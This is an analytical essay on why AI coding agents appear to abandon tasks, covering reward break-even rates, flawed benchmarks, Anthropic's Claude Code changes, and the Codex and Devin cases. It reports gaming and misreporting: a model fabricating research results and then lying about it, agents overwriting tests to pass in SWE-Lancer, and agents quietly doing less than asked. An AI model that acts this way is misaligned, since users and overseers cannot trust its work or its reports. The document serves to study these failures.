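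With a stopping reward of 0.3, an agent with a 60% chance of completing a coding task should begin. If a test then fails and the chance drops to 25%, the agent should quit. This can happen at many points in a long task, so even an agent that starts with a good chance may leave the work half finished. Davidov and colleagues also allow for attempts whose chance of success falls and later recovers. An agent that quits at the first drop abandons these attempts before they can recover.

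Davidov and colleagues, though, treat stopping as a way to avoid wrong answers and wasted computing. They fitted two language models with a small add-on that estimated, as the model reasoned, whether it would reach a correct answer. One model, Phi-3, solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems when it answered all of them. When the add-on stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for rival methods of choosing when to stop. A developer might reasonably want this behavior.

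Davidov and colleagues note that a higher stopping reward saves more computing, because the model abandons more attempts. The company that sets the reward often pays for the computing as well, especially if its customers pay a flat subscription, so it may prefer a higher reward than its users would choose.

### Computing costs, graders and brevity

Nolan reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, made a similar point to Fortune. He said that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this implicit goal can conflict with what users ask for. In the formula, this goal corresponds to a penalty for effort.

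Bengio described laziness as reward hacking, in which models take the easiest route despite their instructions, and as a side effect of misalignment, in which models behave in ways their designers or users did not intend. In Bengio's example, a model told not to fabricate research results fabricates them anyway because that is easier, then lies about it. This kind of concealed giving up requires a grader that misses the fabrication, as in the calculation for the 80 files, so the cost of computing alone cannot explain it.

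Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Fortune that people who graded answers during training tended to prefer long ones, which looked more thorough, so models learned that longer answers scored better. Long answers were expensive, so developers began to reward brevity. Singhal said that if developers overdo this, models quietly start to do less than users asked.

Graders who like long answers make c negative in the formula. With L = 1, no credit for stopping and a bonus of 0.1 for length, the break-even rate is 0.45. If the developer replaces the bonus with a penalty of 0.1, the rate rises to 0.55, and the model gives up on a task with an even chance of success that it would have tried before. Singhal's account can also explain why users complained about essays and truncated code in the same period, since a developer may overcorrect the length of some kinds of answer and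 undercorrect others.

But the preference for long answers concerns text that a person reads, and may have little to do with how many files an agent opens. Developers can also ask for brevity in a product's instructions without changing the reward, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. Neither Bengio nor Singhal gave Fortune any measurements. Their explanations make a penalty for effort plausible, but they don't establish that any particular model was trained with one.

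### A benchmark that paid for doing nothing

The payoffs in these examples are invented, because developers rarely publish the ones they use. Many benchmarks have public scoring rules, however, and at least one gave full marks for doing nothing.

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in June 2024. In each task an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. As *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) explains, the agent passes if its actions leave the database in the same state as a reference series of actions would. This is sensible because an agent can often reach the right result in several ways.

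Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. According to Kang (2025) in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a good agent looks up the ticket, discovers that the airline doesn't allow a refund and refuses the request. This leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so both get the same score.

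Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this with an agent that returned only empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, matching the share of impossible tasks in each set. An agent based on GPT-4o, which talked to the customers, looked up their bookings and tried to apply the airline's rules, had scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points lower than the empty-response agent.

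Doing nothing still failed every solvable task, so group-relative training on these tasks would never have rewarded inaction over success on a solvable one. The danger arises when a model cannot tell which tasks are impossible. Doing nothing would earn such a model an average reward of 0.38 on the airline tasks, so trying would earn more reward only if the model passed more than 38% of them. The GPT-4o agent fell short of that. On the retail tasks the threshold was only 6%, so inaction would have been a poor strategy for almost any agent.

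Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that tau-bench was not the only one with such a fault. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has tasks for which the correct answer is "N/A", and the model that judged the answers also accepted an empty reply. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. That is closer to concealed giving up, though it takes some initiative. Tau-bench also rewarded agents for saying too much. An agent that dumped the contents of the database into its replies scored 40% on the airline tasks, because a few tasks only checked whether the reply contained certain text.

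Training can also favor giving up when a benchmark marks good work as a failure. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser problems no longer worked because the websites they relied on had changed. If a developer used such a problem in training, every honest attempt would count as a failure. Giving up would then score better than trying, unless the developer penalized it as heavily as a failed attempt. An agent trained on enough broken tasks might learn that a certain kind of work is hopeless, even though a user's version of it would be feasible.

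*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a system that learned to give up because of how its trials were scored. The researchers trained controllers, programs that choose an agent's next move, on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In evaluation, the controllers chose to hand off the task at all 6,771 decisions. The benchmark scores a conversation only if the agent or the customer has ended it, and the researchers had cut their trial runs short. A hand-off ends the conversation by itself, so it was the only move that could earn a score.

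The researchers blamed their own set-up and concluded that they could not infer anything about the controllers' abilities from the result. But it does show how easily a set-up can favor abstention by accident. Many training runs have a step limit. If an agent gets some credit for handing off early but none for work that the limit interrupts, training will favor early hand-offs more than it should.

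### What was corrected

Zhu, Kang and the other auditors released a patch for tau-bench. According to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the patch stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38%.

Other people found different faults in the same tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version that keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the rejected tasks involved dates that had already passed. Others had answer keys that required cancelling flights against the airline's policy, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed. These errors made giving up look worse than it was, while the credit for doing nothing had the opposite effect.

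Sierra later made its own corrections in *𝜏³-Bench*. The announcement says the company fixed wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks and tightened the scoring, with help from an Amazon audit and contributions from Anthropic and others. It doesn't mention the credit for doing nothing.

Some of that credit may remain in tau2-bench. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve agents, uses the tau2-bench reward unchanged for its airline task. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer every fact the task requires. A judge also records whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but this doesn't affect the score. A silent agent would fail any task that requires it to communicate facts. However, Keren and colleagues note that the main reward leaves out communication checks in most tasks. On an impossible task without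 such a check, an agent that ended the conversation without looking anything up would probably still pass.

### A benchmark is not a training reward

An objection to all this evidence is that benchmarks measure finished models, so a flawed score could make a model lazy only if that score were used in training.

Developers do sometimes train agents on tau2-bench. According to Sierra's documentation, the benchmark now supports reinforcement learning and has separate tasks for training and testing. AReaL's *Customer Service Agent Training with Tau2 Benchmark* gives a worked example of training agents on its retail, airline and telecom tasks, with GRPO as one of the methods. inclusionAI publishes similar instructions, and advises developers to increase the randomness of the model's output during training so that it tries a wider variety of approaches. This will produce more runs in which the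 agent quits early, and if the reward for quitting is too high, training will reinforce it.

Benchmarks can also influence a model indirectly, because a company that chooses between two versions partly by their scores will sometimes prefer the one that gains from a flaw in the benchmark. Anthropic reported a tau-bench score when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kang says every leading AI company has used the benchmark. Choosing by score is a much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, in which a model can exploit the same flaw thousands of times in one run.

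Still, most people who train on tau2-bench with public tools don't make Claude Code or Codex. The 38% result also concerns the original tau-bench, and none of these sources shows that an AI company trained a commercial agent on it. Companies may check their private rewards more carefully than academics check a benchmark, since a flaw could spoil an expensive training run. But companies need far more tasks than the 50 in the airline set, and outsiders can't audit those tasks. Tau-bench was public and widely used for about a year before Zhu and colleagues published the do-nothing score, so a similar flaw in a private reward could easily go unnoticed for as long.

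## The view that product settings are to blame

A company can make an agent look lazy without retraining the model, because the harness and settings limit how much of the model's ability reaches the user. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but did not fix significantly more bugs. Results most often got worse after changes to the code that manages the model's context or communicates with the model. Every such regression the researchers documented had passed the project's automated checks. They note that users tend to blame the model when an update makes an agent worse.

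This is good evidence that the harness matters, but the later releases of Qwen Code made the agent do more work per task, while users of Claude Code complained that it did less. The best-documented case of a harness making an agent do less comes from Anthropic's account of spring 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code

On 23 April 2026 Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to three changes.

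| Change | In force | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same two models who left a session idle for over an hour |
| Limit of 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Users of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

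Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. It announced the change in a Claude Code dialog, and most users kept the new default. The setting also controls file reading and check-ins, so a lower default could lead to both skipped checks and needless questions.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measured how the effort setting affects a later model, Opus 4.8, on 110 programming tasks in Claude Code. The model took 31.3 actions per task at low effort, 35.5 at medium, 39.8 at high and 54.4 at extra-high. After its last edit, it tried to review its changes in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra-high. A low setting clearly makes this agent skip checks. But the number of actions fell by only 11% from high to medium, the change Anthropic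 made in March.

The second change was meant to save time and computation. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. From 26 March, it was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of that session.

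Suppose Claude is adding date checks to the twelve forms in the online shop. After the fifth, it decides that two of the remaining forms need a special check, which it will write last. The user then goes to lunch. When work resumes, Claude's edits are still in the conversation but its plan is gone, so it may repeat a step, ask a question it had already settled, or finish without writing the two special checks. Anthropic lists forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool among the symptoms, but not quitting. However, a user who finds two forms without checks can't easily tell whether Claude forgot them or gave up on them.

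Anthropic introduced the word limit because Opus 4.7 wrote too much. The instruction allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Agents often use the text between tool calls to note what they have found and what remains, so the limit may have hurt their work as well as their reports. A 100-word report on twelve forms may also fail to mention the ones the agent skipped. The limit could therefore keep an agent from admitting that work is missing, even if the reward had not changed.

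Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and found, in one evaluation, that the limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. That is a modest drop, and Anthropic did not explain what the evaluation measured.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened waits. The company accepted this tradeoff, but later called it the wrong one. If the tests only checked whether the final code worked, they would not have detected any increase in needless questions.

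The bug was harder to find. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, while automated tests usually start a new session and run without a pause. Idle sessions are common. Willison had 11 of them open when Anthropic published its account, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

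According to Anthropic, a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. This suggests that the bug affected fewer people than the number of complaints might imply. The word limit passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow to show the loss.

The three changes overlapped and affected users differently. In the last days of March, a user who had kept the default effort and often left sessions open could have experienced both reduced effort and lost reasoning. Another who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing until the word limit arrived on 16 April. Across all users, the effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

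### The dispute over thinking depth

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit closely match the three causes. The dates fit less well. Anthropic added the word limit two weeks after Laurenzo filed the complaint. The last logged cases of Claude trying to get out of work date from 25 March, the day before the reasoning bug began. Of the three causes, only the lower default effort could explain the logged cases.

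Much of the decline was older than that too. The full text of the audit, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, is based on that one user's logs. It estimates how much Claude reasoned in each block of thinking:

| | Early February | Late February | Start of March | After 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning per block (characters) | 2,200 | 720 | 560 | 600 |
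| File reads per edit, by week | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Phrases caught by the stop hook | 0 | 0 | 0 | about ten a day |

By the last week of February, before Anthropic changed the default, the estimated amount of reasoning had fallen by two thirds. File reads per edit had halved, which was about 70% of their eventual fall. The amount of reasoning hardly changed after 4 March.

The effort setting also seems too weak to explain the fall in file reads. Badertdinov and Golubev's reported shares of actions imply 1.40 reads per file change at high effort and 1.35 at medium, a drop of about 3%. The audit found a drop of 70%, though Badertdinov and Golubev tested a different model, Opus 4.8, on different tasks.

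Boris Cherny of Anthropic named a better candidate for the cause in *Issue*, the Hacker News thread about the audit. Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, so that the model decides how long to reason instead of working with a fixed budget. File reads per edit fell from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking tended to work better across the board. Anthropic's account of 23 April omits the switch.

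Users in the thread disagreed about whether product settings caused the decline. virtualritz, who had used high effort since Opus 4.6 came out, got roughly the old quality back by switching adaptive thinking off, though tokens then ran out 40% faster. noxa, who claimed to have written the audit, reported shallow reasoning even with adaptive thinking off and effort at its maximum. If noxa had used those settings all along, neither the new default nor adaptive thinking can explain the decline, but noxa may have switched to them later to try to fix the problem.

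A third user, data-ottawa, reviewed 118 conversations with Opus 4.6 at high effort and classed 43% of them as frustrating. The main reasons were wrong answers, ignored instructions and overcomplicated solutions, and the review had no category for giving up.

Cherny's objection that the logs no longer contained Claude's reasoning does not apply to February, because all of it was still visible until 4 March. For later weeks, benvanik's audit estimated the length of the reasoning from a signature attached to each block. The estimated and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.97 where both were available, but outsiders can't check whether that correlation held after the reasoning was hidden.

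The audit also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. In March, the median reasoning length ranged from 373 characters at 7 pm Pacific time to 3,281 at 1 am. But the 1 am figure comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning, and with adaptive thinking the length also depends on what the user asks for at that hour.

The audit's baseline is small. Its percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period, which ended on 12 February, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same weeks, benvanik went from running at most three sessions at a time, on two parts of one project, to running ten or more across ten projects. One commenter suspected that dozens of agents had left the code too messy for any model to maintain.

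The zero in the last row of the table is even less reliable, because the hook probably wasn't running in early February. benvanik added each phrase to the hook after a specific incident, and the audit describes the hook as unnecessary in the good period.

### Does less thinking make an agent give up?

According to the audit, when Claude's thinking is shallow, it "defaults to the cheapest action available", such as editing a file without reading it, stopping before the work is finished or blaming a failure on something else. The idea is that continuing takes thought, because the agent has to work out what is left to do. This explanation seems plausible for unread files, since deciding which files to read is a large part of planning an edit.

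The view is less convincing as an explanation for stopping early and dodging responsibility. An agent that thinks less about the date checks could just as well rush through all twelve forms and get half of them wrong. If it instead stops after the fifth form to ask "should I continue?", something made that reply likely when the model doesn't deliberate. A supporter of the reward view would say that the setting exposed a habit from training.

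A product setting and a reward could together produce the complaint. Suppose the reward makes trying worthwhile only above a break-even success rate of 70%, and Claude would complete a certain task 75% of the time at high effort and 65% at medium. If Claude has learned to maximize this reward, it will attempt the task at high effort and hand it back at medium. Restoring high effort would then remove the complaint, even though the reward hasn't changed. Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, lowering the effort would lead to more failed attempts but would not make Claude hand back more tasks.

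Adaptive thinking makes it even harder to separate the effects of product settings from those of training. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude judges on each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, and that some turns contain no reasoning. Anthropic chose to turn this on in the product, but the model presumably learned in training when to think. If that training penalized reasoning, the model would have learned to think less than some users want.

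A few users saw similar behaviour outside Claude Code, in products that Anthropic's three changes did not affect. In the *Issue* thread, an Amazon employee who used Opus 4.6 through Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, noticed almost at once that it tended to "hack something together", and went back to Opus 4.5. A user of another harness, opencode, also kept returning to the 4.5 models. These are anecdotes, and other products have settings of their own. But Opus 4.6 was new in February, so part of the decline in the audit may come from the model and the way Anthropic trained it.

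The changes also don't easily explain the complaints about Opus 4.7 asking "should we stop here?" in the middle of a task. Claude Code ran that model at extra-high effort by default, and Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug before releasing the model. The word limit is the only change left that could explain the complaints, and it was in place for just four days.

### What Anthropic's account rules out

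If Anthropic is right that the API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected, then Claude Code's decline between early March and mid-April did not come from a quietly substituted, newly trained model. A changed reward therefore can't explain it. Anthropic's account also makes deliberate sabotage less plausible, since ordinary mistakes can explain much of what users saw.

Comparing Claude Code before and after 4 March shows the effect of the product setting, but it does not rule out that Opus 4.6 had learned to give up too easily before Anthropic released it, because the model's training was the same on both dates. Anthropic also did not publish counts of early stops or needless questions before and after each fix, so nobody outside the company knows how many the fixes prevented.

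The list may also be missing some product causes. InfoQ reports that Reddit users complained about Claude Code passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Another Reddit user found that the instructions to be brief were still in place after Anthropic announced their removal.

Anthropic's account gives the reward view a little support. Anthropic wrote that it used several tools to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, including training and instructions. So at least one developer does train for brevity, as Singhal told Fortune. Anthropic did not say whether the training involved a length penalty, or whether it affected how much work the model did as well as how much it wrote.

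### Codex and Devin

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex six months earlier, after the release of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the Codex team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. Tests showed that the changes OpenAI had made to Codex's instructions over the previous two months were not to blame.

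The finding most relevant to unfinished work was that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Codex compacts a conversation that nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) by having the model summarise it and start again from the summary. A task left out of the summary may never get done, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. But OpenAI also found Codex retrying slow commands with longer and longer time limits, which is too much persistence.

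The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traced it to a security measure that OpenAI had added to the Codex harness at the end of September 2025, and reported the fault with benchmarks on 8 January 2026. A fix followed the next day. The fault first shipped in version 0.43, and OpenAI had run evaluations on every version since 0.40, so its tests covered the faulty version but missed the fault.

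A clearer case of giving up comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. When Cognition rebuilt Devin on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, describes how it consistently underestimated the space it had left. Cognition's remedy was to enable a window of a million tokens. (A larger window doesn't always help: one Claude Code user in the Hacker News thread got the old quality back by turning the million-token window off.)

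A product setting fixed the symptom in Devin, but the model had been stopping early while it still had room in its context window. It may have learned to do this in training, if runs ended when the window filled up and interrupted work earned no reward, much as in the shortened tau2-bench trials.

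## The view that models imitate people or that users misjudge them

An agent may also look lazy because it imitates people who put work off, or because users have become harder to please while its work has stayed the same. Either could happen even if training never rewarded the agent for giving up and its settings are correct. Both ideas date back to the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023.

### The winter break hypothesis

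In December 2023 some users suggested that GPT-4 was slowing down for the winter because people do. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* explains that ChatGPT sends the model the date in a hidden note with each query. The model learned to write from human text, and Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that people may have written less detailed text in December than in May. If so, a model that is given a December date and imitates December writing would write less.

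This argument depends on the date, because a model's training text doesn't change after its release. Imitation alone would make the model equally lazy all year and could not explain a sudden wave of complaints.

Rob Lynch, the head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He asked the model to write the same piece of machine learning code without libraries 477 times with a May date in its instructions and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters in May and 4,086 in December, a drop of 5%. According to Lynch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in four million tries.

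Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports his objection that the answer lengths don't follow the bell curve a t-test assumes, and that a more suitable test showed no difference. The objection is weaker than it looks, because with 477 answers in each group, the average lengths almost follow a bell curve even if the individual lengths don't.

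The failed replication would matter more, but it may have been too small to detect the effect. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt, possibly the same one, with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Judging by Lynch's figures, answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a test with 80 answers per month would detect an effect as large as the one Lynch found only a little more than half the time.

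So the difference may be real, but winter need not be the cause. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only the date in the instructions of six smaller models, with all randomness switched off. Between two ordinary dates, 38% to 81% of the answers changed in wording, depending on the model, and their length changed by 5% to 27% on average. Many of these changes cancel out over a large set of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Lynch's 5%. But they show that a date can alter an answer even when no holiday is involved, and Lynch compared only two months.

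In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the dates of a whole year. Scores on mathematics problems varied by up to 14 points depending on the date. The researchers looked for a pattern in the multiple-choice results and found no trend over the year. A date on which one model scored well was no more likely than chance to be a good date for another. If models had learned a December slump from human writing, they should have shared it. However, a dip confined to December would barely show in these comparisons, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than effort.

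Length is also a poor measure of abandoned work. The missing 212 characters are about five lines of code, and fewer comments could account for them. Lynch does not report how many programs worked or how many contained placeholders. An agent asked to add date checks to twelve forms may well write a longer answer if it edits five and explains at length how to do the rest than if it finishes all twelve in compact code.

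Arawjo also thought the gap was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear. If answer lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a December answer would have been longer than a May answer about four times in ten.

Several waves of complaints came in spring or summer, which is also evidence against the hypothesis. A broader version of the imitation view is still possible, in which models learned from people to leave work unfinished at any time of year. This version is compatible with the reward view, because group-relative training can reinforce an "I don't know" only if at least one of the sampled answers contains it, and imitation is a likely source of the first ones.

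### Changed behavior and lost ability

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the complaints of summer 2023 more carefully. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers, the same questions.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, answered correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
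| Average length of those answers (characters) | 638 | 4 |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code accepted exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

In the first two rows, the model appears to have stopped trying. When the researchers asked whether 17,077 is prime and told the model to think step by step, the March version wrote out its steps and answered correctly, while the June version just answered "No".

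In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the study showed a change in behavior and not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long first stage of training that developers don't repeat. Developers often adjust its behavior afterwards through fine-tuning, a cheaper stage. The code results fit this explanation well. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers submitted it unchanged. The first version of the study tested only the unchanged code. In a revised version, the researchers removed the marks and found that more of the June code was correct.

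The first version had also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the models were guessing, because the March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite.

The revised study used 500 numbers of each kind and still found a large drop. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, and about two thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would have scored about 84%, which is what the March version got. If the March version worked this way, the June version had lost a useful shortcut rather than a mathematical skill.

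A user who depended on the habit was still worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two kinds of change can feel much the same, because prompts that used to work stop working. In a talk that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to use the same ability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

None of this counts against the reward view. Rewards are applied after the first stage of training, so a model that had learned from them to give up too easily would also behave differently while keeping its abilities. Between two versions of one model, the measured share of opinion questions answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The later version openly declined to answer far more often, though OpenAI may well have wanted that.

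### Users who grow harder to please

In 2023, the idea that users had changed was mostly a guess. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Fortune (2024) reported that some Reddit users thought older versions had worked better, while others thought the early excitement had made them seem better.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) has since supplied evidence. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough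 votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

An influx of more critical voters can't be the whole explanation, because individual voters also became harsher when judging the same pair, by 2.30 points a month. Harder questions seem to explain little of the rise. Adjusting for the topic, difficulty and length of the prompts lowered it from 1.71 points a month to 1.57, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. However, the records don't contain the prompts themselves, so the questions may have become harder in ways the labels don't reflect. Voters hadn't become careless either, since those who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of 2024 as at the start.

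One of the fixed models was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length of its answers on the site showed little trend. That fits OpenAI's statement that it had not changed the model.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu can't tell whether voters had come to expect more or were spotting more mistakes. Either way, people will think a model that hasn't changed is getting worse. But a rise of under two points a month would make discontent build slowly, and many of the complaints came in sudden waves. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on anyone's standards, such as the number of files Claude read per edit in Laurenzo's logs.

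Harsher judgements could even contribute to laziness. Developers use human verdicts in training, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that an answer people accepted in 2023 was more likely to be rejected in 2024. If stricter graders mark more honest attempts as failures but give the same credit as before for admitting defeat, there are more tasks on which giving up earns a higher reward than trying.

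### Bad luck, harder tasks and missing denominators

Chance alone can make an agent seem to be getting worse. If an agent abandons one task in ten and a user gives it ten tasks a week, it will abandon three or more in about 7% of weeks. Over half a year, the user has an 85% chance of seeing at least one such week, and may well conclude that something has broken.

The hidden date also adds some variation. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of test questions between right and wrong. Overall scores barely moved across the dates they compared, because the gains and losses mostly cancelled. A user who keeps retrying one question can therefore see a model get worse at it overnight even though its overall performance has barely changed.

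People give an agent harder work as they come to trust it. If an agent completes 90% of small fixes and 60% of large ones, a user who moves from small fixes to an even mix of the two will see failures rise from 10% to 25%, although the agent is the same. Something like this may have happened on Laurenzo's team as it took on more projects at once.

Most complaints also omit the number of tasks on which the same thing could have gone wrong. If an agent runs a million sessions a day and quits early in 1% of them, and users post about one in every thousand of those failures, there will be ten posts a day. If a story about lazy agents spreads and users start posting about one failure in a hundred, there will be a hundred posts a day, even though the agent hasn't changed. If instead the agent quits early twice as often and no story spreads, there will be only twenty.

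The Arena records may show such a crowd effect. On 7 August 2024, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. The new voters may have judged more harshly or asked harder questions.

### What happens when someone checks

The sceptics had a reasonable case in 2023, but the same reasoning would have been wrong in spring 2026, because Anthropic confirmed faults behind complaints that it had at first found hard to tell from normal variation. It credited users who had sent reports through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Willison, who had attributed the 2023 complaints to faded novelty, accepted the 2026 ones.

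Investigators have found a real change behind each big wave of complaints they looked into. GPT-4 behaved differently in June 2023, OpenAI announced a remedy for laziness in January 2024, and the Codex team found several small faults in 2025. These findings are a good reason to investigate when complaints pile up, but they are weaker evidence that the complaints are usually right, because companies change these products all the time and a thorough search will nearly always find something. A search can also miss faults, as OpenAI's missed the one in Codex that johnzfitch later traced.

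Users have been less reliable about causes. In 2023, many believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save on computing. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the drift study was not meant to suggest this. In 2026, many suspected the same of Anthropic and were at most partly right. The lower default effort used less computing, but the other two faults were a bug and an instruction to be brief.

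A user who asks for date checks on twelve forms and finds them on only five knows that the work is unfinished. That is a good enough reason to check the logs, but it doesn't show why the agent left the other seven undone, or whether it stops early in one session in ten or one in ten thousand.

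## The view that agents are paid too little for stopping

Some researchers think most training and testing already gives an agent no reward for stopping, so it learns to guess, bluff and carry on. They think training agents to be more persistent would make matters worse, even though it is the obvious remedy when a user finds date checks on only five of twelve forms.

### Exams that reward guessing

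Students who don't know an answer usually guess, because leaving it blank is certain to score nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers put language models through this kind of exam almost all the time.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a one in five chance of being right. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 8 more right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. It will rank higher on a leaderboard, although most users would prefer the first. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would drop to 36.

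The result doesn't depend on these numbers, because the break-even success rate under right-or-wrong grading is zero. Kalai and colleagues also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which agents try to fix bugs in real software and pass if the software's tests pass. An agent gets no credit there for reporting that it couldn't find the bug or for asking the user a sensible question.

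This argument is about tests, and developers could use a better reward in training. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model trained to admit doubt would score worse on the benchmarks that developers compete on. The difference between tests and training rewards matters less for coding agents, because tests that pass or fail are also a natural training reward. Rewards based on human preferences may have a similar bias. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure.

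Models may be able to judge their own reliability better than their answers suggest. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

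They propose stating the break-even rate and the penalty in the question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The user with good tests could then ask the model to attempt a task when it is more than 17% confident, and the owner of a busy shop could set the threshold at 90%. The same model could serve both if it judges its chances well.

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommends deducting points for errors and giving zero for admitting uncertainty. Under this kind of scoring, Che and colleagues' models stopped answering questions they could solve, so scoring meant to reduce guessing can also cause needless abstention.

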